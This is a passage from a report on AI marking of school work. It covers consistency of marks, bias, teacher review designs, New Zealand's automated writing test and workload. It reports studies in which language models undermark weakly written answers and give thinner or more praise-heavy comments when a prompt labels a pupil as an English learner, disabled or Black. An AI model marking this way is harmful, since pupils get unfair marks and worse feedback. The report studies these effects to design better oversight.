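independent answers. With ρ at just 0.02, an assumed value, 100 answers from each of ten schools are worth about 340 independent ones, and 20 from each of 50 schools about 720. It is therefore better to collect a few answers from many schools. Each school should still check some of its own, in case its scanner or its pupils' handwriting causes errors that the pooled figure hides.

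### Marking the same work again

A single run can make a model look better or worse than it is. In *Evidence for Why You Shouldn't Use AI for Marking and Assessment*, Hedlund describes completing a GCSE history paper and having three models mark it 100 times each. GPT 5.4 gave it 22 to 31 marks out of 52, Gemini 3 Pro gave it 20 to 28, and Claude Opus 4.7 gave it 21 to 35. Hedlund estimates that 21 to 35 marks covers grades 3 to 7.

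Those ranges overstate the variation a teacher would usually see, because 100 runs include some extreme marks. If the marks follow a bell curve, the range over 100 runs is about five standard deviations, so two runs would typically differ by about three marks with Claude and two with the others. The test used only one script, written by an adult, and had no human markers for comparison. A reader who marks English literature exams replied that examiners can be up to seven marks away from the agreed mark on a check script.

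Breaking the marking into small decisions probably makes it more consistent. When Schaus and Ronval marked geometry papers this way, two runs gave the same total in 67.5% of comparisons, and the standard deviation of the difference was 1.1 marks out of 40. Geometry is easier to mark consistently than history, so the method may not explain all of this consistency, but Hedlund also saw most of the variation in the essay questions.

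A newer model can be less consistent than an older one. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, the older gpt-4.1 gave 15 of 23 students the same total every time, while gpt-5 did so for only three. The researchers could set gpt-4.1's temperature to zero, but they could not set gpt-5's below 1.

Three runs will miss some unstable marks. If the model wrongly credits an answer in one run out of five, the chance of seeing the error at least once is 49% in three runs (1 − 0.8³) and 89% in ten. The odd answers from the second step are few enough to run ten times. Extra runs don't enlarge the sample, so five runs on 200 answers are still a test on 200 answers. Consistent marks can also be wrong. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked 60 essays fairly consistently, but its ranking had almost no relation to the human one.

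### Bias in the mark

A model that is right 92% of the time can still make most of its errors on the same few pupils. The GCSE benchmark by Fox and colleagues cannot rule this out, because it gives no results for different groups of pupils. A name or label in the prompt might affect a model's marks, and so might the way a pupil writes, though the evidence is stronger for writing.

*AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) used 116 answers from Grade 9 pupils (aged about 14 or 15) in Hamburg. The pupils explained why one astronaut can hear another in space only when their helmets touch. An expert rated the physics from 0 to 2 and separately rated the vocabulary and sentence structure from 0 to 4, ignoring spelling. Nine trained scoring models and two language models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini,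 then marked the physics.

All eleven systems were more likely to undermark the physics when the writing was weaker. For each one-point drop in language quality, the odds of a mark being too low rather than correct were 1.3 to 3.9 times as high. For example, a system that undermarks 10 answers for every 90 it marks correctly would undermark 13 to 39 for every 90 after a one-point drop. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the link was statistically significant for only five systems and all eleven marked the same answers to the same question. GPT-4.1 tended to undermark in general, with 23% of its marks too low and 4.5% too high.

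Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to keep the content fixed while changing the style. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, reworded each in three ways and told two freely downloadable models to ignore grammar and informal language. In maths and programming, rewording made little difference. Essays lost marks in every version:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B, marks lost out of 10 | Qwen 2.5 72B, marks lost out of 10 |
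|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Slang can make an argument less precise, so some of the loss in marks may be fair. The essays were also the researchers' own, and both models date from 2024. Still, a department should not assume that telling a model to "ignore the style" is enough to make its marking fair.

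Spelling alone may matter less. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), one scoring system's marks barely changed until about 30% of the characters were wrong. But those errors were artificial, and a dyslexic pupil's misspellings follow different patterns.

Whether the models marked English learners less accurately than other pupils depends on the measure. On the primary school essays in Huang and Wilson's study, GPT-4o's QWK was 0.67 for English learners and 0.74 for other pupils, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 0.61 and 0.71. But the average size of the models' errors on total scores did not differ significantly between the groups. QWK falls when a group's marks are closer together, which may explain part of the gap. After allowing for essay quality, being an English learner explained only about 1% to 2% of the variation in the errors.

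Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o mark about 5,600 essays from US grades 6 to 12 and, in separate sessions, guess each writer's sex and first language. Its errors hardly differed by sex. When it guessed a writer's language background correctly, its errors were on average 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones, on a scale from 1 to 6. When it guessed wrongly or was unsure, the difference almost disappeared. This does not prove that GPT-4o penalised pupils for being non-native, because the essays that most clearly reveal a second language may also be the hardest to mark.

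The evidence on ethnicity is older and weaker. The Hechinger Report describes a 2024 exercise by ETS in which GPT-4o, compared with human markers, was harsher on essays by Asian American pupils than on those by other pupils. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) summarises a study in which ChatGPT 3.5 changed its marks for identical writing when the prompt gave a different race, income or type of school. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) shows a single essay that scored higher when labelled "White" than when labelled "Black". That one pair of marks is weak evidence, because a model can give the same essay different marks even when the label stays the same.

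A name alone may have little effect on a model's decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, changed only the applicant's name in 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference. This is only partly reassuring for schools, because none of the requests involved marking and the models nearly always recognised obvious tests of bias.

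Evidence on dialect is indirect too. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models preferred to continue African American English text in Standard American English. A model with that preference might undermark a pupil who writes "it don't relight", but the study did not test marking. Research on how models mark the work of pupils with special educational needs seems to be even scarcer.

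### Bias in the comment

A pupil can get a worse comment than a classmate even when the mark is right. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o, 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14. They asked for comments on each essay several times, changing only a sentence that labelled the pupil, such as "The student is Black / African American." For each label, they found the 20 words that most distinguished its comments and measured how common those words were with and without the label.

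| Label in the prompt | Share of distinctive words without the label | Share with the label | Change in the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% | More about spelling and grammar, less about evidence and argument |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% | More encouragement and simplification, less analysis |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% | More praise and talk of personal experience, less correction |
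| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% | Warmer and more personal |

The percentages exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the researchers chose the words from the same comments in which they counted them. The changes in content are harder to dismiss, because English learners need help with their arguments as much as other pupils do, and praise doesn't tell Black pupils what to improve. All four models are now old, and the study did not measure whether the comments affected learning.

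When Tan and colleagues used names instead of labels, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Few teachers would type a pupil's ethnicity into a prompt, but many might mention a learning disability, and a marking tool connected to school records could add that information automatically. A teacher who wants shorter sentences for a dyslexic pupil can ask for them without mentioning the diagnosis. A department can also request comments on 20 essays with and without the label in the prompt, then check whether the comments produced with the label still include advice about content.

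### Is anonymous marking by a model fairer?

One argument for machine marking is that a model can't favour a pupil if it has no information about them. Teachers know their pupils, and their judgements often differ from anonymous results. Times Higher Education's *‘Bias’ in predicted A-level grades casts doubt on admissions role* (2026) reports on a study of 351,373 pupils in England, in which teachers predicted higher A-level grades for girls than for boys who went on to get the same results. *Measuring systematic gaps in teacher judgement*, by Cassagneau-Francis, Macmillan and colleagues, compared pupils ranked just above and just below grade boundaries that teachers had drawn. It also found a bias towards girls and, in one version, towards white pupils.

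Other research on ethnicity has mixed results. In *Discrimination in Grading?*, Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme (2026) compared the school grades of pupils in Germany with their results on anonymous tests, using more than 80,000 pupils for each subject. Pupils from immigrant families scored lower on both, but the gap was smaller in the teachers' grades, by 0.26 standard deviations in German and 0.20 in maths. About half of this advantage arose because these pupils were more often in schools or classes with lenient grading. They also review experiments on exam and essay marking, which typically find discrimination against minority pupils, and studies from England, whose results vary by ethnic group and subject.

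Part of the disagreement may be statistical. Suppose two groups have different average attainment, and consider only the pupils who score 60 on a test. Those from the lower-scoring group are more likely to have scored above their true attainment. A teacher who judges every pupil's attainment correctly will therefore give them slightly lower grades on average, which will look like bias in a simple comparison of pupils with the same score. Bredtmann and colleagues cite an American study that corrected for this kind of error and found that teachers rated Black pupils higher than White pupils with the same test performance.

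Most of this research is about grades or predictions that reflect months of work, and German grades also include oral participation. The research is therefore weak evidence that teachers mark a ten-mark quiz unfairly.

Removing names should reduce any bias that depends on knowing the pupil, including bias in favour of disadvantaged pupils. But a school can do that without a language model, by having two teachers swap unnamed scripts. Removing names also leaves the writing unchanged. Feser and Tschisgale point out that physics teachers, too, tend to underrate understanding when pupils express it badly, so a teacher checking the model's marks may not notice when it undermarks such answers. They suggest sending weakly written answers to the teacher with a reminder to judge only the science, though they have not tested whether this works.

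The claim that anonymous machine marking is fairer is most plausible for short answers and maths, where style matters little and a pupil's reputation might otherwise sway the teacher. The claim remains unproven for essays and written explanations, because there seems to be no large study in which teachers and a current model mark the same school answers with and without names.

### Why one school cannot settle the question

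In the earlier example, the model marked 16 of 200 answers wrongly. If 40 of those answers came from pupils learning English as an additional language, and the model marked 5 of the 40 wrongly (12.5%) and 11 of the other 160 (7%), the test would be too small to establish whether the model was biased against these pupils. The 95% interval for the difference in error rates runs from about 5 percentage points in their favour to 17 points against them, so there could be no bias or a large one.

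To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between error rates p₁ and p₂, a test needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers from each group. For rates of 7% and 12%, that is about 535. If the school draws answers at random and one pupil in five is learning English, it needs about 1,900 in total. For a group that makes up 2% of pupils, it needs nearly 17,000. Checking many groups brings another problem, because ten independent comparisons have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm even if the model treats everyone equally.

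Studies designed for this purpose are correspondingly large. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) uses 1,100 essays from each of 11 first-language groups, all from a test of English for university applicants. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses about 30,000 answers from English learners to each of several questions in California's Grade 8 science test. The typical gap between English learners and other pupils was 0.54 marks out of 2, whether people or a trained scoring model did the marking. This is good evidence that the trained model did not widen the gap, but the result does not carry over to a general-purpose model given a prompt.

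A school can run a smaller test by taking 40 answers, writing a second version of each with different phrasing but the same content, and having the model mark both. Comparing two versions of the same answer removes the effect of differences between pupils. If repeated runs vary as little as Schaus and Ronval's did, 40 pairs would show the average effect of phrasing to within about a third of a mark. Two teachers should first confirm, without seeing the model's marks, that both versions of each answer deserve the same mark. The test can't show how the model treats real groups of pupils, whose answers differ in more than one way.

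Most of this testing therefore falls to suppliers and ministries. A supplier that marks work for hundreds of schools can collect enough answers much more easily than a single school can. It should publish the number of answers tested in each group and the rates of undeserved and wrongly refused marks, for each type of task and model version. A school can't check a general claim that the tool is "unbiased". Ministries can require suppliers to publish these figures and can also publish their own, as New Zealand has done for its national writing assessment.

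A ministry could also build a shared bank of answers that two teachers have marked blind, with extra answers from small groups of pupils. Suppliers would need some of these to improve their tools. The ministry should keep the rest secret so that nobody can adjust a model to the answers used to test it.

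## Designing the teacher's review

A model that has passed its test will still get some marks wrong. At an error rate of 8%, a class of 30 taking a ten-question quiz would receive 24 wrong marks out of 300. The third claim in the safety case is that the teacher's review catches the errors that matter. This depends mostly on which answers the teacher reads and whether the teacher sees the model's mark before judging the work.

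### Six designs and the errors they leave

| Design | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every mark, with the model's mark on screen | A teacher looks at every pupil's work | Attention fades, and the visible mark sways the teacher |
| Dual marking: judging each answer first, then looking at the model's mark | The teacher's judgement is independent | The marking itself takes as long as before |
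| Checking a random sample | It gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate | Most scattered errors stay |
| Checking answers that software flags as uncertain | The teacher finds more errors per answer read | Errors the model makes confidently stay |
| Checking work near a cut score | It protects the decisions that matter most | Errors elsewhere stay, and most quizzes have no cut score |
| Checking only when a pupil asks | It takes the least work | Pupils seldom query an undeserved mark |

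The number of wrong marks left after a review is

errors left = E × (1 − s × d),

where E is the number of errors, s is the share of them among the answers the teacher reads, and d is the share of those that the teacher notices and corrects. The next table applies this to the 24 errors. The values of s and d are assumptions for illustration.

| Review | Answers read | s | d | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
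| Clicking through every mark | 300, at a glance | 100% | 10% | About 22 |
| Reading every answer with the model's mark visible | 300 | 100% | 70% | About 7 |
| Dual marking every answer | 300 | 100% | 90% | About 2 |
| Reading a random fifth | 60 | 20% | 70% | About 21 |
| Reading a flagged fifth | 60 | 60% | 70% | About 14 |
| Dual marking a flagged fifth | 60 | 60% | 90% | About 11 |
| Waiting for pupils to query wrongly refused marks | A few | 50% | 33% | 20 |

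Reading everything leaves half as many errors as reading only the flagged fifth, but takes five times as much reading. The comparison also assumes that the teacher never changes a correct mark to a wrong one. If the teacher does this to 2% of the correct marks they read, a full review adds between five and six new errors and ends with about 13, while the flagged review adds about one and ends with about 15. Most of the advantage of reading everything is then lost.

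Checking a random fifth of the answers can help a teacher find repeated mistakes. It looks almost useless here because the formula treats errors as scattered. Suppose 12 of the 24 errors are the same mistake, such as crediting a lit splint. A random sample of 60 answers has a 93% chance of including at least one of the 12, and a teacher who spots one can search for the rest. The sample also gives a rough estimate of the model's accuracy on this class. Five errors in 60 answers, for example, would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 4% to 18%.

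The two most important assumptions are that a teacher who can see the model's mark notices 70% of errors and that the flagged fifth contains 60% of all errors.

### How a visible mark sways the teacher

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) provides the best evidence on the first assumption. It reports an experiment with 1,339 serving teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise in their own subject with a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, and others saw work that deserved 2. The researchers also randomly varied whether they attributed the mark to a colleague or to an AI system. A checklist showed which of the answer's five parts were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. The teachers then gave their own mark.

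| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, three too low | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5, three too high | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers left more of the harsh error uncorrected when they thought an AI had made it. The raw averages differ by about 14%, and the researchers report a 22% difference after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location. The label made no statistically significant difference for the generous error. The effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although the differences between these groups are uncertain.

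For a school, how far the reviewed marks were from the fair mark matters more than the difference between labels. A teacher who left the mark of 5 unchanged would be 3 marks from the fair mark. After review, the average distance was still about half of that for harsh errors and about 60% of it for generous ones, whichever label the teacher saw. These teachers had a checklist in view and only one exercise to mark, so the 70% figure looks optimistic for a teacher marking their twenty-fifth quiz in an evening.

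Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its errors, explains only the difference between the labels. The rest may be due to anchoring, in which any number already on the page pulls a judgement towards it. The experiment cannot show how strong anchoring was, because every teacher saw a suggested mark, and some would hesitate to give 2 out of 10 even without one. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a registered trial from some of the same universities, includes a group that sees no suggestion, but its results do not seem to be published yet.

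The psychological explanation for the effect is also unsettled. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of it to teachers assuming that a strict AI is a competent one. But the teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, and they gave those ratings only after marking the work.

Generous errors are also harder for a reviewer to correct because a missing criticism leaves nothing to check. In a university trial reported in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants preferred an AI that was too strict to one that was too lenient, because they could easily check any criticism the AI made. One admitted that they might skip over a passage the AI had wrongly called good. Since pupils who get an undeserved tick tend to stop looking for their mistake, a teacher with little time should probably check the ticks before the crosses.

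### What reviewers do when told to oversee a model

Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI* describes a year-long pilot of marking tools in 38 UK colleges and universities. Jisc set few rules, but it required a person to keep oversight wherever AI marked work or gave feedback. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* explains why this was hard. AI feedback that looked like a complete evaluation could steer staff, and checking could shrink to a glance at the work and the AI's comments before clicking "next".

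Jisc found some logic in shallow checking, although it looks like carelessness. The institutions were using AI to reduce workload, so staff expected to trust its output to some extent. A lecturer who closely checked every piece of work and every comment would have little reason to use the tool. Jisc drew on community sessions, feedback forms and conversations and did not count missed errors, so it can explain how shallow checking arises but can't say how common it is.

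Reviewers can also try to check too much. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops at a German university with 12 people who had marked computing or psychology work before. Each had 20 minutes to check 82 answers that OpenAI's o4-mini had marked, or about 15 seconds an answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found they could not finish, and described the work as inefficient and frustrating. Some felt useless or bored.

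For future marking, the workshop participants chose to read only some of the answers: those with zero or full marks, unusual answers, cases where a harsh mark would make a student fail, and answers on which the AI was least confident. Two of the four groups designed a screen without an accept-or-reject button for each answer, because such buttons encourage people to re-mark everything. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. The workshops did not test how many errors any of these strategies would catch.

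One participant who had concentrated on answers with full marks felt bad about taking points away. Another thought that too many points "do not hurt the student". That is reasonable for a university exam, where a lost mark can mean a fail. But in a practice quiz, undeserved marks do more harm than lost ones, and a school should tell its reviewers this.

The reviewers in both settings lacked a clear job. Tom Moule, who leads the Jisc pilot's work on AI, said in Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026) that the roles should be separated, with the person doing the part that needs the most expertise. "Check the AI's marking" is too vague an instruction for this, but a teacher can carry out a specific one such as "Read these 60 answers and decide whether each tick is deserved".

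### Judging first

Jisc proposes dual marking, in which the teacher reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI's feedback. The teacher then gives the tool those notes and any objections to its first draft, and the tool writes a second. The teacher concentrates on how well the work succeeds as a whole and what stands out, while the AI goes through the marking criteria and writes the detailed feedback. Staff can do this in TeacherMatic or with a customised version of ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini.

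Software can require teachers to mark the work before they see the model's output. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), a field experiment on a university course with 11 teaching assistants, a browser extension showed AI drafts of feedback only after the teaching assistant had finished grading, so the drafts could influence the comments but not the marks. Teachers without such software can get the same protection by writing down their own mark before opening the model's.

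Dual marking suits essays much better than quizzes. Deciding what an essay is worth may take a teacher less time than writing a page of useful comments, so the AI can still take over a large part of the work by writing the comments. On a one-mark question, judging the answer is the whole task, so dual-marking all 300 answers saves the teacher no work. For quizzes, a sensible compromise is to dual-mark a small, well-chosen set of answers.

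Graide, another tool in the pilot, looks for patterns that link features of a student's work to comments the teacher has already written on similar work, and suggests those comments again. It does not use a language model. The teacher then checks whether each suggestion matches their earlier judgements, which is a narrower question than whether someone else's mark is right. This check does not protect against a mistake in the teacher's original comment.

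Markly, a tool built by Singapore's education ministry, also starts from the teacher's marking. Tushara (2026) reports in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* that geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can now use it, and that some secondary schools are piloting it for English, history and social studies. Ghazali Abdul Wahab, who leads English teaching at one of the pilot schools, first marked three to five scripts in detail and fed them into Markly so that it could learn his style. The tool then suggests comments on content and language. Teachers review each suggestion, and edit or reject it if necessary, before pupils see any feedback, and they remain responsible for all of it.

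This shows the teacher the suggestion first, so it protects less against steering than dual marking does. Matching the teacher's style could also make a wrong comment harder to notice. Ghazali limits the risk by leaving Markly's grading feature off. His pupils use the comments to revise their drafts, and he grades the finished work without AI, so there is no machine mark to anchor his judgement.

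An edit-or-reject design usefully records what teachers change. If a test has shown that about 8% of a model's marks are wrong and teachers change only 1%, they are missing most of the errors. A ministry could make this comparison for every school without watching anyone mark. A high rate of changes is harder to interpret, because teachers also rewrite sound comments to suit a particular child.

### Can the model's confidence choose the answers to check?

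Reviewing only the flagged marks would be worthwhile if they made up a fifth of all marks but contained 60% of the errors. The easiest way to choose which marks to flag is to prompt the model for a confidence rating on each one, but these ratings are unreliable.

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, compared three measures of confidence in seven freely downloadable models, using more than 22,000 answers in chemistry, general science and electronics. The first was the model's own rating of its confidence from 1 to 10. The second was how often its marks agreed when it marked the same answer five times. The third was the probability it assigned to the word "yes" or "no" as it gave its verdict. The models' own ratings matched their real accuracy best, and used a fifth as much computation as marking every answer five times.

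Even so, the ratings separated right marks from wrong ones only weakly. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct mark has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best-calibrated model had an average AUC of 0.67. Across the self-ratings and the yes-or-no probabilities, 86% of scores were above 0.8, so a teacher who checked only marks with scores below 0.5 would check almost nothing. Marking the work five times was no better at separating right marks from wrong ones, because all five runs agreed on about 90% of marks.

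In the worked example, a flag with an AUC of 0.67 would place about 39% of the errors in the least confident fifth of answers, instead of 60%, if the confidence scores for right and wrong marks follow bell curves of equal width. A teacher who noticed 70% of those errors would leave between 17 and 18 wrong marks instead of 14. The flag would need an AUC of about 0.81 to place 60% of the errors in that fifth.

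In the same study, if no more than 5% of the unchecked marks could be wrong, the best runs could leave only 11% to 20% of answers for teachers to skip. But those models got about a fifth of all the marks in that set wrong before any review. A stronger model would make fewer errors, so a school could leave more of its marks unchecked.

Answers can be flagged for teachers more accurately if people have already marked some answers. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) combined a model's confidence with a measure of how ambiguous each answer was. They grouped marked answers by meaning and checked whether people had given similar answers the same mark. A new answer that fell into a group with mixed marks counted as risky. The model was right on 70% of all answers. When the researchers set aside the 40% with the lowest combined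 confidence, it was right on 90% of the rest.

Those figures imply that the 40% of answers set aside contained about 80% of the errors, which makes the flag useful. But the method needed about 450 human-marked answers to learn from, and a tenth of the marks on the supposedly safe answers were still wrong. The model was also small. Cong and colleagues found a different measure of confidence to be best than Vasquez Ferrer did, perhaps because they adjusted every measure against human marks before comparing them. Neither study found a single measure that worked well by itself.

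Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) made a similar correction in *CHiL(L)Grader* to a model they had trained further on marked answers. Before the correction, the model gave confidence scores near 0.99 even when it was wrong. Afterwards, the system could mark 35% to 65% of answers by itself, depending on the question set, with a QWK of at least 0.80. It sent the rest to a person and learned from the person's corrections. A supplier could build this into a product, but a teacher could not set it up in a chat window.

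Other signals need no training. A teacher can flag answers that the model failed to mark, answers with doubtful transcriptions, and answers that look correct but use unexpected words. A second model is of limited help because models share many of their errors. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that averaging repeated runs of the same model does not remove a consistent bias.

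A department can use the trial it has already run to check whether a flag works. In the earlier example, the model marked 16 of 200 answers wrongly. If 10 of those errors are among the 40 answers with the lowest confidence, flagging those 40 would catch 62% of the errors. With so few errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 39% to 82%, so the teacher should also read a few unflagged answers.

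### New Zealand's literacy writing test

Schools can learn from how New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA, chooses which automatically marked scripts people should check. This is the most fully documented review of automated marking in schools. It covers a national writing test that pupils must pass for the NCEA, the country's main school qualification, so the marking is not low-stakes. The marker is also a trained scoring model rather than a general model with a prompt.

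NZQA introduced automated scoring in 2025, mainly to return results sooner. *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026) reports that NZQA used a commercial model for live marking that year while it developed its own. NZQA says it first used its own model for live marking in May 2026. Pupils write two pieces, and each receives a mark from 0 to 4 for accuracy, content, language and structure.

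*NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) examined the results for the authority that August. About 16,500 scripts, roughly 30% of the total, went to human markers, who could not see the model's scores.

| Why a script went to a human marker | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| The software flagged low confidence or a safety concern | 5,500 |
| The model gave it scores of 1 or 4 | Up to 1,000 |
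| Its score was near the pass mark | 10,000 |

The review compares the two sets of marks on 32,406 pieces of writing:

| | Each element, out of 4 | Total for one piece, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 79.6% | 40.1% |
| Within one mark | 99.8% | 84.5% |
| QWK | 0.763 | 0.872 |
| Model's average minus the markers' | −0.07 | −0.29 |

The earlier review reports agreement between two human markers at a QWK of about 0.6 per element, but that figure comes from other research on a different writing test. Nobody has reported how closely two people agree on these scripts, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

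Dong and Darr also warn that the scripts are not a representative sample. NZQA picked them because they were risky, so the figures don't show how well the model marks scripts in general. The selection could make the model look worse, because it includes scripts the model found difficult. It could also raise exact agreement, because so many scripts near the pass mark deserve the same score. For language in one of the four tasks, the model matched the human marker on 87% of pieces, but giving every piece a 3 would have matched on 82%.

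Checking only extreme scores also misses some errors. A check of the scripts that the model gave a 4 can reveal undeserved 4s, but not scripts that deserved a 4 and got a 3. For structure in the same task, the model gave a 3 to 652 of the 1,044 pieces that human markers gave a 4. Some of these appear in the data only because NZQA had selected the scripts for another reason. General language models also tend to mark the best work too low and the worst too high, as in the University of Cambridge test of undergraduate essays. A teacher who checks only the top and bottom of the model's ranking will miss pupils wrongly placed in the middle.

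The subgroup results are mostly reassuring. Exact agreement was 80.7% for Māori pupils and 79.1% for others, 79.6% for both Pacific and non-Pacific pupils, and 80.1% for both girls and boys, though nearly half the pieces had no recorded gender. Dong and Darr found no substantial added bias. However, in all four tasks the model slightly widened the gap between Pacific pupils and others, on average from about 0.10 to 0.13 marks out of 4. It also widened the gap between pupils with the fewest and the most socioeconomic barriers, from about 0.20 to 0.23. Over a whole test of 32 marks, each increase comes to about a quarter of a mark. The review's agreement rates for the socioeconomic groups do not match its counts for 2026 and look like figures from 2025, so they are best left aside.

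Dong and Darr think the model is fit for continued use but suggest changes to the checks. NZQA could remove blank scripts automatically, since 1,360 of them made up about a quarter of the flagged scripts in a 2025 round. It could also add a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts, perhaps with two markers for each. If exact agreement is about 80%, a random sample of that size, unlike any number of specially chosen scripts, would estimate the true figure to within 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

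Because agreement near the pass mark is high, Dong and Darr suggest that NZQA could either check fewer scripts in that range or let markers see the model's scores and review them. The Greek experiment is a strong reason to check fewer scripts and keep the marking blind. Markers who can see the model's score will probably agree with it more often, whether or not it is right, and the agreement figures will no longer show how accurate the model is.

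Work near a grade boundary most needs the teacher's review, because a small bias there can change the grade. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* reports that, even with a detailed rubric, the AI marked university exam papers an average of 0.68 marks out of 20 higher than the human marker did. It concludes that such marking can assist a lecturer but should not replace one near a grade boundary.

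### Is review only a formality?

The sceptical view is that a teacher's check mainly reassures people. A school adopts the model to reduce marking, which gives teachers a reason not to check closely. The Greek teachers left much of an obvious error uncorrected even when checking was their only task. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, says in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) that distrust of AI did not make the teachers more vigilant. Approval by a named person may also hide the problem, because parents will assume that somebody has read the work.

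Some reviewers, however, do improve on the model. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), experienced markers' agreement with the reference scores rose from a QWK of 0.71 to 0.77 when they saw a model's scores and explanations, compared with 0.73 for the model alone. The markers particularly valued a confidence signal that showed them which essays to look at closely. Tian and colleagues report that the teachers in the Washington State pilot also treated the software's output as provisional and stepped in when comments and grades did not match. These teachers were paid volunteers, though, so they were probably more attentive than most.

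These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a visible mark can raise a reviewer's average accuracy when it is nearly right and still prevent them from correcting it fully when it is badly wrong. In the essay study, the model's score was usually a fair starting point, and the markers had a reason to look harder at particular essays. The Greek teachers saw a single mark that was three points out. The Greek result matters more for a safety case, because the review is meant to catch bad errors.

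Telling teachers to be careful probably helps only a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested warnings on a classification task unrelated to marking. Afterwards, 93% of the people who had been warned said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others, but the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly. Megalokonomou, quoted in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, thinks teachers need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. The team is developing training for this.

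The sceptics are therefore right to object to having teachers approve every mark on screen, which is the easiest design for a supplier to build. The evidence better supports a small review with a definite target. For a ten-question quiz, a teacher could judge about 60 answers before seeing the model's marks: 40 picked out by a tested flag, mostly unusual answers that the model marked correct, and 20 chosen at random. This design is a judgement based on separate pieces of evidence, because no published trial seems to have compared such designs in schools.

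A department can test how many wrong marks its own reviewers catch. A colleague changes 20 correct marks to wrong ones, keeps a list, and restores any that the reviewer misses before pupils see their results. If the reviewer finds 8 of the 20, the detection rate is 40%, with a plausible range of about 22% to 61%. A reviewer who read all 300 answers and caught 40% of the errors would miss about 14 of the model's 24, the same number that would remain after a careful reading of only the 60 flagged answers.

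## Working out whether teachers save time

The fourth claim in the safety case is that teachers still save time once checking is included. A model that marks a class set in a minute can still take up a teacher's time, because somebody has to scan the work, set up the task and review the marks. How much time a school could save depends first on how long marking takes now.

### How long marking takes

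The Department for Education's latest annual survey of more than 10,700 teachers and leaders found that full-time teachers in England work about 50 hours a week (Chantler-Hicks, *Teacher and leader workload rates remain high*, 2026). Only a quarter of teachers consider their workload acceptable (Tes, *Just 1 in 4 teachers say workload is acceptable*, 2026).

The *WLTL Wave 4 research report* gives the previous year's results, with more detail about marking. In 2025, 38% of teachers and middle leaders felt that they spent too much time on marking, down from 43% in 2024. More felt this way about general administration (71%), following up bad behaviour (59%) and planning lessons (41%). In secondary schools, views on marking varied widely by subject. 55% of English teachers and 54% of biology teachers said they spent too much time on it, compared with 31% of maths teachers and 19% of music teachers.

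Those figures record opinions about marking, not hours spent on it. *Can a code-based approach to marking and feedback reduce teachers' workload?* (Morris, Gorard and colleagues, 2023) reports hours from a trial in 103 secondary schools in England. At the start, 833 teachers of English reported spending an average of 7.9 hours on marking and feedback in their last full week, about a sixth of their working time. They all taught GCSE classes, and English produces a lot of long answers, so the average for all teachers is probably lower. The trial also began in 2018, before teachers had language models.

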